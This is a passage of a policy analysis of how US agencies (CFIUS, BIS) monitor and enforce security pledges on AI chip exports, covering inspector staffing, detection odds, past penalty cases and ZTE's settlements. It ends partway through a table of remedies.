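The security officer can see the most, because they work in the building and can check the list of accounts on any day. GAO read 19 CFIUS agreements and found that 17 required the company to hire people who met set criteria. One agreement gave the company 14 days to nominate a security officer, who had to be a resident US citizen with no other nationality and be eligible for a Secret-level clearance. Officials interview the candidates and can reject them, but the company pays the salary. An American doing this job in Abu Dhabi might also depend on the company for a residence permit. That would make it even more important for officials to get advance notice of a planned dismissal, as Google's cable agreement requires.

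Colin Costello, who represented the intelligence agencies on CFIUS until 2020, told MLex that companies report most violations themselves. If so, an honest security officer may be more useful than several visiting inspectors. But self-reporting is least reliable when managers have chosen to break the agreement.

A security director can hear about a plan before the company acts on it, but rarely sees the servers. The director also depends on the shareholders to keep the seat. CFIUS fined one company for a vacant security director's seat after its majority shareholders had organised the removal of all the independent directors. A pledge from a company with one dominant owner, such as G42, should therefore forbid the owner to remove the security director without American consent.

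An outside auditor reviews a fixed past period, while an outside monitor works with the company continuously and reports to the agencies. Eight of the 19 agreements GAO reviewed required one or the other. One required a company to replace certain software and hire a monitor to review the replacement on site. A promise to remove Huawei equipment would need a similar arrangement. The agencies can reject the firm chosen, but the company pays it, as in Google's cable agreement.

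There is good evidence that having companies pay their own auditors distorts the results. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. These auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central pool and had other people repeat some of the readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and their factories then cut pollution.

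Under a chip pledge, the company could pay for monitoring through an account that the agency controls. The agency could choose the monitoring firm, replace it every few years and have a second firm repeat some of the checks. CFIUS's published practice is less strict. According to its *Annual Report to Congress* for 2025, some recent agreements require monitors, auditors and security staff to avoid or disclose conflicts of interest.

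Using a commercial partner as the monitor costs Washington nothing, and the partner may see more than an auditor would. But Microsoft and Nvidia both had money at stake in the companies they were monitoring, G42 and Megaspeed respectively. Officials could make a partner more useful by requiring it to report suspected breaches directly to them and penalizing it for staying silent.

### How many American inspectors there are

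At the end of 2025, CFIUS was monitoring 234 agreements and conditions. It had adopted measures for 25 of that year's notified deals, clearing 15 of them after signing an agreement, and had ended 23 older arrangements. The 40 site visits that year amounted to about one for every six agreements, but the agencies give priority to riskier and more complex agreements and to companies with a poor record.

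On a thorough visit, officials interview executives and junior staff, read records, and test who can get into rooms and computer systems. GAO found that officials often bring specialists on visits, such as Navy engineers or Army chemists.

GAO had to leave each agency's staff numbers out of its public report. The Defense Department aims for about 15 agreements per case officer. At that ratio, 234 agreements would need about 16 officers, and the real need is higher because at least two agencies share each agreement made since 2019. MLex reports that the Treasury's whole CFIUS programme had 88 full-time posts in fiscal 2023 and 122 in 2024, though many of those people review new deals. When GAO last updated its findings, the Treasury had not completed the recommended analysis of whether its larger monitoring staff was enough. In August 2025, a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee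 (2025) asked GAO to examine how well compliance monitoring works, including its staffing and resources.

The work is heaviest at the start, when officials must approve the company's security staff, policies and auditors. If they miss a deadline, they may lose the chance to object. The law firm Covington's client alert *Update on Current CFIUS Operations and Key Takeaways from 2025 Annual Report* (2026) says that a government shutdown from February to the end of April this year left a substantial backlog and slowed some deals, including ones that needed mitigation.

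BIS matters more for chips, and it is growing. Congress gave it $235 million for fiscal 2026, according to Torres Trade Law, less than the $303 million requested. The figures below are for its enforcement arm. They come from congressional testimony by Peters (2026), who runs that arm, and by his superior, Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*. The number of officers abroad in 2025 comes from Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025).

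| | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 | Requested for fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcement budget | $87 million | $122 million | $301 million |
| Enforcement posts | not given | 299 | 669 |
| Officials posted abroad | 12 | 25 | 65 |

The 12 were export control officers, while Kessler counted "enforcement officials", so some of the apparent growth abroad may come from the different definitions. Both men told Congress that the enforcement staff were spread thin, though an agency asking for money has an incentive to say so.

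The Bureau of Industry and Security completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. All but 54 took place after the goods had shipped. Officers stationed abroad did about 88% of all the checks, or roughly 1,620. If there were 12 such officers all year, each averaged about 135 checks, or more than two a week. That schedule leaves an officer time to confirm that a server is at its declared location, but not to spend two weeks reading a cloud company's customer accounts.

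BIS has also lost track of some checks. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) found that of the 642 checks on exports to China and Hong Kong selected over five years, 99 were still open in BIS's records, and officers had never carried out 23 of those. Managers learned of the overdue checks from the auditors, partly because the case system sends no reminders. In 13 cases with bad results, staff had not put the Chinese parties on the internal watch list. In fiscal 2024, BIS selected 174 of about 1.79 million exports for a check, or roughly one in 10,000. That ratio understates a chip smuggler's risk of being checked, because BIS tries to pick risky shipments and most exports are harmless.

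BIS accepted the auditors' recommendations. In a separate audit of checks related to Russia and Belarus, the Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General found weaknesses in how BIS chose high-risk shipments to check.

### What a sample can catch

Suppose a data centre is renting chips to a forbidden customer and goes on doing so. On each visit an inspector examines a share *s* of the relevant activity, such as a tenth of the customer accounts. If the breach is in that share, the inspector recognises it with probability *d*. One visit therefore finds the breach with probability *sd* and misses it with probability 1 − *sd*. If the visits are independent, the chance that all *n* of them miss it is (1 − *sd*)ⁿ, so:

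chance of detection = 1 − (1 − *sd*)ⁿ

The two sets of numbers below are invented, but the thin one is generous by CFIUS's standards, since it assumes a visit every year.

| | Thin monitoring | Dense monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Share examined on each visit (*s*) | 10% | 30% |
| Chance of recognising a breach in that share (*d*) | 50% | 80% |
| Chance that one visit finds it (*sd*) | 5% | 24% |
| Visits in three years (*n*) | 3 | 12 |
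| Chance of detection within three years | 14% | 96% |

It would take 59 thin annual visits to reach a 95% chance of finding the breach. Better visits and more frequent visits help about equally here. Three dense visits a year apart would find the breach 56% of the time, and twelve thin visits would find it 46% of the time.

The formula assumes a lasting breach. A forbidden three-month rental, which is long enough to train a large model, would overlap with only one quarterly visit. Even dense monitoring would therefore have only a 24% chance of catching it in progress, and an annual visit would usually fall outside the rental period. Usage logs that the company can't alter would restore much of the lost chance of detection, because an inspector could use them to find a rental that has already ended.

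### When more visits don't help

The multiplication in the formula is valid only if each visit is an independent chance to find the breach, and often it isn't. According to GAO, Treasury guidance tells officials to coordinate with the company and draw up an agenda before a site visit. Google's cable agreement normally allows 48 hours' notice. That is long enough to close an account or coach the staff, and a company that can do this before one visit can do it before every visit, which lowers *d* for all of them at once.

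A well-hidden breach has the same effect without any warning. If the forbidden customer rents through a Singapore company whose paperwork is in order, an inspector who checks only the paperwork will still find nothing wrong on the twelfth visit. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the company has hidden the breach so well that this kind of inspection can't find it. Dense monitoring then has a 48% chance of finding the breach, instead of 96%. Doubling the visits to 24 raises that only to just under 50%.

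The extra money would be better spent on a different kind of check, such as tracing who pays the customer's bills or collecting tips from former employees. Either could expose a shell company whose registration papers look perfect. CFIUS has an email address for tips from the public, which costs almost nothing.

Some notice before an inspection is reasonable, because the right engineers have to be on duty and a data centre can't let strangers walk among live equipment. Inspectors can announce the date but choose which racks and accounts to check after they arrive, and the agreement can also allow a few unannounced visits a year.

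### Inspectors on another government's territory

An American officer in Abu Dhabi can enter a company's premises only if the company consents and the host government tolerates it. Washington's main leverage is its control over the supply of goods. If an officer can't complete a check, for instance because the company restricts access, BIS rates the check "unverified". Staff are then supposed to add the company to the watch list, which brings closer scrutiny of later licences.

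Sometimes the buyer's government obstructs monitoring. China's commerce ministry arranges American end-use checks there and sends its own officials along. In October 2022 BIS announced that if a government prevented a check for 60 days, BIS would start adding the company to a list of unverified buyers, and after another 60 days, to the Entity List. Post-shipment checks in China and Hong Kong rose from 62 in fiscal 2022 to 238 in fiscal 2023, but China also lifted its pandemic travel restrictions in that period, so the threat can't explain the whole increase.

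The Gulf states have been more welcoming, at least in general terms. In the May 2025 framework, the UAE promised to align its national security rules more closely with American ones. But the security terms are unpublished, so outsiders can't tell whether an American officer may enter a G42 building without an invitation. G42's monitoring plan would send information out of the country instead of letting more inspectors in. That is easier for a government to accept, and probably cheaper, but it leaves the company in charge of the equipment that produces the information.

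A host government can also do the policing itself. In July 2025, Malaysia began requiring a permit to export American AI chips or ship them through the country. Local police can search a warehouse or order a bank to hand over records, which American officers there cannot do. In its November 2026 rule, BIS warned that countries tolerating evasion might face import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status under US export rules. That warning gives ministers a reason to stop smuggling, but it may also make them reluctant to report the cases they find to Washington.

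The UAE government can hardly count as an independent monitor of G42, because the country's national security adviser controls the company. American officials would need their own access or a monitoring firm that both sides trust. A Gulf state might accept joint visits in which one of its officials is present but doesn't choose what the inspectors see. Sensitive records could stay in the country, where inspectors would read them and take away an agreed summary. Customers' files could be off limits. In return, the pledge should count a refused visit as a breach, because otherwise a company with something to hide would be safest refusing.

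More inspectors would cost little compared with the value of the chips. Kessler's request would add $179 million and 370 enforcement posts, or about $480,000 a post. Posts abroad probably cost more, but even at twice that amount, four extra officers for the Gulf would cost less than $4 million a year. By comparison, G42's 35,000 chips were worth roughly $1 billion.

### Checking the computation itself

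Some researchers want to verify what the chips have been doing, so that inspectors depend less on visits and paperwork. *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a system for checking compliance with rules on training large models. Software built into each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights in its memory, and the developer would keep a record of every training run. An inspector would later pick some chips at random, ask the developer which run produced each snapshot, and test the answer by repeating parts of that run on computers that both sides trust.

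Inspectors can check a small sample of chips, because a large training run needs many chips for a long time. If 1% of a site's chips took part in a forbidden run, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them 95% of the time. The chip maker must change its software, and the developer must store the records and give up some secrecy. Someone must also keep track of where the chips are, or a company could train on unregistered ones. Shavit's paper proposes this design but does not test it, and it leaves several technical problems open, including how to prove that a training record is genuine.

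The method would also fall short for a pledge about customers, because it could show that a model came from an undeclared training run but not who ordered the run. A cloud company's tenants would all have to agree to keep records for the inspector.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp, Marks and colleagues, 2025) compares six approaches to verification. One uses security features inside the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. The paper concludes that governments could eventually combine these so that one would catch what another missed, but that many of the technologies either did not exist yet or had not been tested against a determined cheat. It draws on earlier research, interviews with experts and the authors' own analysis.

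A pledge could already use the methods that rely on people. It could require the company to protect and reward staff who report breaches to American officials, and to let inspectors interview engineers without a manager present. The technical methods first need a trial in a working data centre with real customers. G42's monitoring system could provide one if the company builds it and publishes how often the checks failed and why.

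## How breaches of past agreements came to light

Companies have broken security promises to the US government before. How officials found out is the best available evidence of how well monitors work, though there are few cases. CFIUS has published nine penalties, eight of them for breaking an agreement, a letter of assurance or an order. The FCC has also revoked the licences of two Chinese-owned telecoms businesses that had broken letters of assurance. For most of its penalties, CFIUS has published what the company did wrong but not who discovered it.

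### The first CFIUS fines

In 2018 CFIUS fined an unnamed company $1 million for repeatedly breaking an agreement signed two years earlier. The company had not set up the required security policies or sent adequate reports. Until then the committee had focused on correcting companies' behaviour and on outside verification, according to the law firm Davis Polk's note on the case, *CFIUS Imposes $1 Million Civil Monetary Penalty for Breach of Mitigation Agreement*. The public learned of the fine only on 12 April 2019, from a brief statement on the CFIUS website, as the DealLawyers blog reported in *National Security* (2019). CFIUS has not explained how it discovered the breaches, but officials waiting for reports would have noticed that they were missing.

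In 2019 another company paid $750,000 for failing to restrict and monitor access to protected data. This broke an interim order, a set of temporary restrictions that CFIUS imposes while it is still dealing with a transaction. The two companies' penalties were the only civil penalties between the committee's creation in 1975 and the end of 2022, according to the U.S. Treasury's *CFIUS Enforcement*, although Congress gave CFIUS enforcement powers only partway through that period.

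Three fines followed in 2023. Two companies paid $200,000 and $100,000 for missing the deadline to sell a foreign investor's stake in a US business, a breach officials can detect just by checking the date. CFIUS found that both had repeatedly broken other terms and had not warned officials in time. It made some allowance for the pandemic, which had made selling difficult.

The largest fine that year, $990,000, was for breaching a letter of assurance that required a US business to state on its website that it had a foreign owner. The statement was missing on two occasions. Managers were involved, and the company had no compliance procedures or training. It hadn't reported the breach, so CFIUS must have learned of it some other way. Any customer could have seen that the statement was missing, but customers didn't know the company had promised it because the letter was confidential.

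### The 2024 fines and T-Mobile

A company paid $8.5 million in a 2024 settlement with CFIUS after its majority shareholders left the security director's seat vacant and the board's government security committee stopped functioning. The shareholders had thereby removed the people whose job was to report breaches of the company's agreement with CFIUS. The settlement also closed an investigation into whether the company had breached the agreement by passing intellectual property to third parties, but CFIUS announced no finding on that question.

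In another 2024 case, the parties to an agreement failed to move sensitive assets into a protected subsidiary when a deal closed, as they were required to, which could have given the foreign buyer access to the assets. The buyer agreed to sell its interest in the subsidiary and pay $18 million, part of which CFIUS may waive. A chip pledge that relied on a separate subsidiary to hold the chips could fail in the same way on its first day.

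Another fine was for false statements rather than a breached agreement. A foreign buyer had submitted five false statements, including forged documents and signatures, and some concerned the source of its money. CFIUS discovered this through its own investigation and rejected the filing, and the parties abandoned the deal. The fine was $1.25 million, the maximum at the time, or $250,000 for each false statement according to the law firm White & Case's *CFIUS Announces Enforcement Updates, Including Details on Large Penalty Assessments*.

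T-Mobile's $60 million fine is by far the largest. The mobile operator, whose biggest shareholder is Deutsche Telekom of Germany, signed a national security agreement in 2018 as part of its merger with Sprint. Between August 2020 and June 2021, soon after the merger, it failed to prevent unauthorised access to some sensitive data. It also reported some of the incidents late, which delayed CFIUS's investigation. CFIUS concluded that the violations had harmed national security. T-Mobile blamed technical problems while it was combining its systems with Sprint's, and said it had reported the incidents promptly.

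According to the law firm Hunton, CFIUS sent T-Mobile a notice of penalty in 2023 and announced the fine on 14 August 2024, more than three years after the last incident. T-Mobile is the only company on the list that CFIUS has named, and CFIUS named it because the company had already disclosed the agreement.

CFIUS evidently learned some of what it knows about the case from T-Mobile. The agreement required the company to report incidents, and it reported at least some of them. But a company has reasons to delay reporting an incident, such as wanting to find out first how serious it is. A fixed deadline, like the one in Google's cable agreement, makes such a delay a violation in itself.

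### 2025 and 2026

As of late July 2026, the CFIUS list of penalties included none from 2025 or 2026. The committee's annual report for 2025 also disclosed none, though the law firm Pillsbury warns that this does not mean there were none. CFIUS made two formal findings of noncompliance in 2025, both about mandatory filing rules.

The most important recent case, which went to court, involved Suirui, a Chinese company. In 2020 it bought Jupiter Systems, an American maker of video-display equipment used in military and critical infrastructure systems. Suirui did not report the purchase to CFIUS, which asked for a filing only in 2024. CFIUS found that a company on a US list of Chinese military companies indirectly held an interest in Suirui and could appoint one of its directors. In July 2025 President Trump ordered Suirui to sell Jupiter within 120 days.

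CFIUS extended the deadline, but Suirui missed it. The Justice Department sued in February 2026, the first time it had gone to court to enforce such an order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Department of Justice's First Lawsuit Enforcing a Presidential Order* (2026). Suirui said it was willing to sell on reasonable terms and argued that CFIUS had not shown it enough of the evidence. On 26 May the court rejected that argument and ordered the transfer of Jupiter to a receiver while the case continues. Both sides agreed that Suirui still owned the company, so nobody had to prove the breach. Noticing the purchase had been harder, and CFIUS took about four years to ask about it.

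In October 2026, the Treasury issued the first fine under a newer programme that covers American investments in Chinese technology. According to *Treasury Issues First Penalty Under Outbound Investment Security Program, Fining Amidi $200,000* (2026), a Chinese fund controlled by the American firm Amidi invested about $92,478 in a Chinese AI and robotics company, and Amidi did not tell the Treasury. The case does not involve a pledge, but it shows that officials can find a very small investment made through a foreign subsidiary, where a company might also hide a Chinese holding it had promised to sell.

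### Breaches that end in a letter

CFIUS told Congress that "many instances of noncompliance do not result in a penalty". Often the agencies send a letter recording the violation and take no further action, although they may count it against the company if it breaks the terms again. They generally do this for first-time, accidental breaches that did not harm national security and had little potential to. They also tend to be more lenient when the company reports the breach promptly and fixes it quickly.

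Some of CFIUS's examples sound more serious. One company transferred assets to a firm controlled by certain foreign persons, violating a CFIUS order. Others failed to keep protected information on a separate network or to prevent unauthorised access to restricted intellectual property. A chip pledge would be written to prevent all of these kinds of breach. CFIUS may have had good reasons for leniency in each case, but it has not published them, and White & Case notes that CFIUS does not say how many such letters it sends.

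### China Telecom Americas

China Telecom (Americas), the US arm of a Chinese state-owned carrier, signed a letter of assurance in July 2007, and the FCC made compliance with it a condition of the company's licences for international service. In April 2020 the Justice Department and other agencies recommended that the FCC revoke those licences. One reason they gave was that their monitoring had revealed breaches of at least two of the letter's five provisions, according to Crowell & Moring (2020).

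The company had promised to take "all practicable measures" to prevent unauthorised access to US records, and a company and an agency can disagree for years about what that requires. It had also promised to tell the Justice Department, the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security about material changes to its services and about anything that needed a notice or application to the FCC. A failure to report an FCC application would be simple to find by comparing the FCC's files with the notices the other agencies had received.

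The letter was nearly 13 years old when the agencies reported the breaches, and oversight had been light for most of that time. *Threats to U.S. Networks*, a bipartisan report published in June 2020 by the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, found that officials had visited the Chinese state-owned carriers that had security agreements only a handful of times in more than a decade. Lawfare's *Senate Report Finds Poor Executive Branch Oversight of Chinese State-Owned Telecoms* describes Team Telecom in that period as an ad hoc group. President Trump gave it a formal structure by executive order on 4 April 2020, five days before the agencies sent the FCC their recommendation. The senators behind the report later described almost twenty years of supervision as "little-to-no oversight" in a statement from the Senate Homeland Security Committee.

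The FCC voted to revoke the licences in October 2021, and the senators called it the first revocation on national security grounds. The FCC's *Order on Revocation and Termination* (2021) based the decision mainly on the company's Chinese state ownership and on a "changed national security environment" since the FCC first licensed it. The order also found that the company had lacked candour with the agencies and that new conditions would not solve the problem. The FCC cited the "willful violation" of two provisions of the letter as a separate ground for ending the international licences.

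China Telecom asked the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, to overturn the FCC's decision, arguing that it should have had a fuller hearing. The FCC had decided the case after two rounds of written submissions and one round of public comments. The court ruled for the FCC. The agencies had also submitted classified evidence, but the FCC said it would have reached the same result without it.

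### Pacific Networks and ComNet

Pacific Networks and its subsidiary ComNet, owned by the Chinese state conglomerate CITIC, signed a letter of assurance in 2009. The FCC opened proceedings against them in 2021 and revoked their licences in March 2022. It found that they posed similar risks, had not been candid with officials and had broken their letter. The D.C. Circuit upheld that decision too, in 2023.

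China Unicom Americas, another state-owned carrier, had signed no such letter but still lost its licences in January 2022. The other carriers' breaches gave the FCC an extra legal ground against them, but probably did not decide the outcome. Officials had changed their minds about Chinese ownership, and then checked whether the companies had kept promises made years before.

### Who found out

| Case | Broken promise or order | How long | How officials learned of it | Result |
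|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed company, 2018 | Set up security policies and send adequate reports | Up to two years | Unknown; the agencies were waiting for the reports | $1 million fine |
| Unnamed company, 2019 | Restrict access to protected data | Unknown | Unknown | $750,000 fine |
| Two unnamed companies, 2023 | Sell a foreign stake by a deadline | Unknown | Probably agency review, since neither gave timely notice | Fines of $200,000 and $100,000 |
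| Unnamed company, 2023 | State its foreign ownership online | Two periods of unknown length | Unknown, but not the company's own report | $990,000 fine |
| Unnamed company, 2024 | Keep a security director in place | Unknown | Unknown | $8.5 million fine |
| Several unnamed parties, 2024 | Move assets to a protected subsidiary | From the day the deal closed | Unknown | $18 million fine; sale of the buyer's interest |
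| T-Mobile, 2024 | Protect data and report incidents promptly | August 2020 to June 2021 | At least partly the company's own reports, some of them late | $60 million fine |
| China Telecom Americas | Protect US records and report changes | Unknown, within 2007 to 2020 | Agency review | Loss of licences |
| Pacific Networks and ComNet | Keep a 2009 letter of assurance | Unknown, within 2009 to 2022 | Agency review | Loss of licences |
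| Suirui | Sell Jupiter Systems by a deadline | Over six months past the original date | Agency review, then agreed in court | Court-appointed receiver |

Agency review is the most common source in this table, but it mostly caught breaches that were easy to see, such as a missed sale date. No published case lists a third-party monitor or a security director as the source. Monitors and directors may rarely catch anything, they may catch small problems early, before a fine is needed, or CFIUS may leave them out of its summaries.

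CFIUS's published list almost certainly undercounts the breaches that companies reported themselves. Only T-Mobile's case shows any sign of a self-report, although Costello, the former CFIUS official, considers self-reports the main source of known violations. CFIUS treats a prompt report as a reason to send a letter instead of imposing a fine, so the breaches that companies report early are the least likely to be on the list.

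Outside pressure prompted some of those reports. In October 2026 the network-equipment maker Extreme Networks agreed to pay about $976,000 over sales to a Russian weapons manufacturer. It had disclosed the sales to the Justice Department because press coverage was imminent, according to Morrison Foerster's *DOJ National Security Division Issues First “Near-Miss” Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2026). An official table would count this as the company's own report, though journalists had forced it. In 2018 the Chinese equipment maker ZTE likewise admitted misleading BIS only after BIS had asked for documents.

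Journalists found several of the best-known failures, none of which appears in the CFIUS list. ProPublica exposed Microsoft's digital escorts, and BuzzFeed News published the recordings about access to TikTok data from China. In both cases the material came from insiders. Reporters also wrote about Megaspeed well before the US government blacklisted it in November 2026 (CNA, *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed over Nvidia scandal*, 2026), although the Commerce Department had reportedly opened its own investigation first.

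Intelligence is the hardest source to assess because officials seldom confirm it, so outsiders can't tell how often it starts a case. It contributed to the China Telecom case and is reportedly the basis for the allegation that G42 passed on technology that helped Chinese missiles.

CFIUS discloses more about how it finds unreported deals than about how it finds broken agreements. For 2025 it lists sources including tips, press reports, classified reporting, commercial databases and referrals from other agencies. It identified thousands of possible cases, investigated 90, opened official inquiries into 62 and asked for nine filings. A similar count for broken agreements would fill some of the gaps in the table above.

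The number of fines for breaking CFIUS agreements is unclear. CFIUS's report on 2024 counted four, plus one for a false filing, according to Export Compliance Daily (2025). Its website also describes one fine for a false filing, but only three for breaking agreements. Either CFIUS counted the $18 million case more than once, perhaps because it had several parties, or there is a fine that it has never described.

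### What a small number of fines can mean

The small number of fines could mean that companies keep their word, since they have valuable American businesses to protect and most of them probably have no wish to help Beijing. It could also mean that the government hardly enforces anything.

CFIUS published eight fines for breaches between 2018 and 2025, an average of one a year. That is about 0.4% a year of the 234 agreements and conditions in force at the end of 2025. Two very different situations would produce that rate, so it can't settle the argument. The percentages below are invented.

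| | Mostly honest companies | Weak enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Agreements broken in a year | 2% | 40% |
| Breaches that officials discover | 50% | 10% |
| Discovered breaches that lead to a published fine | 40% | 10% |
| Agreements fined in a year | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Breaches that nobody discovers, out of 234 agreements | about 2 | about 84 |

Some evidence goes against the optimistic reading. CFIUS says that many breaches go unfined. The number of fines also closely follows changes in policy. White & Case points out that CFIUS issued none for three years after its new regulations took effect in February 2020, then issued several after it published penalty guidelines in 2022. Dishonesty by companies is unlikely to have risen that much in a single year. The Chinese carriers also kept their licences for more than a decade while officials rarely visited them.

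The pessimistic reading also goes too far, because agreements can be enforced without fines. If officials find an open account during a visit and the company closes it that afternoon, the agreement has worked. A drop in fines therefore doesn't prove that inspectors have stopped finding problems. Site visits rose from 43 in 2023 to a peak in 2024, the year of the largest fines, then halved in 2025, when CFIUS disclosed no fines. But the extra visits don't explain T-Mobile's fine, because its breach dated from 2020 and 2021 and its notice of penalty came before visits increased.

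Random checks would do more to settle the question. CFIUS concentrates its visits on risky agreements, so the results are a poor guide to the others. If it thoroughly checked 40 agreements chosen at random and found no breach, it could be 95% confident that companies were breaking fewer than about 7% of its agreements in ways that a thorough check can detect. CFIUS could publish that result without naming any company. There are far fewer chip pledges, so BIS could check every one.

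## Making a breach cost more than it gains

A company that expects no punishment has little reason to fear an inspector. Economists put the point as a simple condition. A company that cares only about money keeps a promise if

*p* × *L* > *G*

where *p* is the chance that officials discover a breach, *L* is what the company then loses, and *G* is what it gains by breaking the promise.

### A worked example

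Suppose a Gulf data-centre company has promised not to serve Chinese developers. It has 10,000 American chips and expects 20,000 more next year. A Chinese developer, working through a shell company, offers to rent 2,000 of the chips for $50 million (*G*) more than other customers would pay.

If officials discover the rental, the company could lose three things:

- **Money, through a fine.** BIS can demand up to twice the value of the transaction. If the chips cost $30,000 each and BIS treats the price of all 2,000 as the value, the limit is $120 million.
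- **American support for the chips it already has.** Suppose that doing without repairs, spare parts and software updates costs it $100 million in lost business.
- **The next delivery.** If each of the 20,000 chips would have earned $15,000 in profit over its working life, the company loses $300 million.

The table uses the detection rates from the earlier comparison of thin and dense monitoring. The other figures are invented, except for the limit on the fine.

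| What the company loses | *L* | Expected loss with thin monitoring (*p* = 14%) | Expected loss with dense monitoring (*p* = 96%) | Lowest *p* that deters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The fine | $120 million | $17 million | $115 million | 42% |
| The fine and American support | $220 million | $31 million | $211 million | 23% |
| The fine, support and the next delivery | $520 million | $73 million | $499 million | 10% |

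With thin monitoring, the company would refuse the Chinese offer only if it risked all three penalties: a fine, the loss of American support and the loss of its next delivery. With dense monitoring, the fine alone would deter it.

The formula simplifies real decisions. Penalties can come late, as T-Mobile's did, and managers may care less about a loss that their successors will have to explain. An owner may also want something from Beijing that can't be valued in money. The formula also assumes that a company acts as a single person, which caused trouble in the closest real precedent.

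### ZTE's first settlement

ZTE, a Chinese maker of phones and network equipment, relied on American components. For years it breached the US embargo on Iran by using American equipment to build telecoms networks there, and it also shipped equipment to North Korea. In 2011 its legal department drafted a memorandum on evading the export rules, which its chief executive approved. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Activating Suspended Denial Order Relating to Zhongxing Telecommunications Equipment Corporation*, ZTE falsely told American agents that it had stopped shipping to Iran in 2012. In early 2016 it formed a team to destroy or hide the records of later business, and each member faced a penalty of 1 million yuan (about $150,000) for talking. ZTE's outside lawyers passed on its false statements without knowing they were false.

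BIS had put ZTE on the Entity List before they settled, according to the law firm Akin Gump. In March 2017 ZTE admitted 380 violations and agreed to pay $1.19 billion in civil and criminal penalties. It also pleaded guilty to conspiracy, obstruction of justice and making a false statement, and accepted three years of probation under an independent monitor, according to US Immigration and Customs Enforcement.

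BIS suspended $300 million of the fine for seven years, along with a denial order, which bars a company from any dealings in goods covered by US export rules. If ZTE broke the terms, BIS could impose both.

### The false letters and the 2018 ban

ZTE had also promised to discipline the people responsible. In letters of November 2016 and July 2017, it told the government that it had taken, or would take, action against 39 employees and officials. On 2 February 2018, BIS asked for each person's job title, pay and bonuses. ZTE then admitted that it had not sent the letters of reprimand it had described, and it sent them about a month after BIS's request. All but one of the relevant employees had received their 2016 bonuses.

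In its defence, ZTE asked why it would risk a $300 million fine and a ban that "would effectively destroy the Company" to avoid sending letters and cutting bonuses. This is a good argument under the deterrence condition, because the potential loss was far larger than the gain. BIS replied that ZTE had taken equally unwise risks throughout the investigation. The people who protected their colleagues' bonuses probably weren't thinking about the company's survival or expecting anyone to ask for the payroll.

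BIS concluded that another $300 million penalty was unlikely to make ZTE honest, since the $892 million it had already paid had not. On 15 April 2018 BIS activated the denial order in full, for seven years ending in March 2025.

On 9 May, ZTE told investors that its "major operating activities" had ceased (Meyer, *One of the World's Biggest Phone Firms Is Stopping Operations*, 2018). The stoppage lasted three months. ZTE lost 7.8 billion yuan ($1.1 billion) in the first half of the year, compared with a profit of 2.3 billion yuan a year earlier, and its revenue fell 27% (Reuters, *China's ZTE posts 1.1 billion first-half loss*, 2018). Much of the loss probably came from the new penalty ZTE agreed to pay in June.

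### The way back

Four weeks after the ban began, President Trump announced that he was working with President Xi to get ZTE back into business, writing, "Too many jobs in China lost." He did so against the advice of American law enforcement and intelligence officials, according to the law firm Thompson Hine (2018).

In June ZTE signed the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Superseding Settlement Agreement*. It had already paid BIS $361 million, and under the agreement it paid another $1 billion and put $400 million in escrow at an American bank. BIS could take the escrow money without suing if ZTE broke the terms. ZTE also had to replace both companies' boards within 30 days and dismiss every leader ranked senior vice president or higher. BIS suspended a new denial order for ten years, which it could activate if ZTE broke the terms.

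The agreement also created a special compliance coordinator, with a staff of at least six, to monitor ZTE and its subsidiaries worldwide. ZTE pays for this, but BIS chooses the coordinator and only BIS can dismiss them. The coordinator reports equally to BIS and to ZTE's leaders. ZTE may not hire the coordinator or the staff for five years after the order ends, so none of them can earn a job there by going easy on the company. ZTE also agreed to American checks in China outside the usual arrangement with the Chinese commerce ministry.

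American officials lifted the ban in July, shortly after ZTE made the escrow deposit, according to RCR Wireless' *ZTE's management said the vendor expects to return to profits in Q3* (2018). In August, the Commerce Department's *U.S. Department of Commerce Announces Selection of ZTE Special Compliance Coordinator* (2018) named Roscoe Howard, a former federal prosecutor, as the coordinator who would monitor ZTE. The agreement had called for the appointment within 30 days, but BIS announced it only after restoring ZTE's supplies.

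### How ZTE's probation ended

The criminal case had its own probation, which the judge, Ed Kinkeade, extended from three years to five because of the false letters. Near its end, prosecutors in Georgia accused a former ZTE research director and a university professor of using academic visas to bring Chinese nationals to work at ZTE. Prosecutors did not charge ZTE in that case, and the professor pleaded not guilty. Kinkeade ruled that ZTE was legally responsible for the former director's actions, but he let the probation end on 22 March 2022. ZTE had already served the longest term possible, and he called it an "open question" what legal tools the court had left, according to Fox Business' *China's ZTE exits probation after US court ruling*.

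The judge accepted that ZTE, which once had almost no compliance programme, had improved, but summed up its record as "sometimes". ZTE's lawyer said the court's monitor had seen "a sea change". In a letter a few days later, Senator Marco Rubio (2022) cited the visa case as further evidence of noncompliance. On its original terms, ZTE's ten-year settlement with BIS runs until June 2028.

The false letters were easy to detect once someone asked for the right records. ZTE was under a court-appointed monitor at the time, but BIS says its own request brought out the truth, 14 months after the first letter. Every promise in a chip pledge should therefore name a record that officials can check, and they should ask for it early.

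The ban affected ZTE in a way the fines had not, because the company could not make its products without American parts. But the ban was so severe that the president stepped in to end it. Although ZTE still paid another $1 billion and lost its leadership, other companies could reasonably conclude that a total ban was open to negotiation. A ban would also affect a data-centre company more slowly than it affected ZTE, because the chips the company already has would keep working.

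### The remedies and their limits

The figures for current maximum penalties come mostly from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Penalties* page and, for CFIUS, from summaries by the law firms Sullivan & Cromwell (2024) and Cleary Gottlieb.

| Remedy | Current maximum | Weakness against a foreign chip buyer |
|---|---|---|
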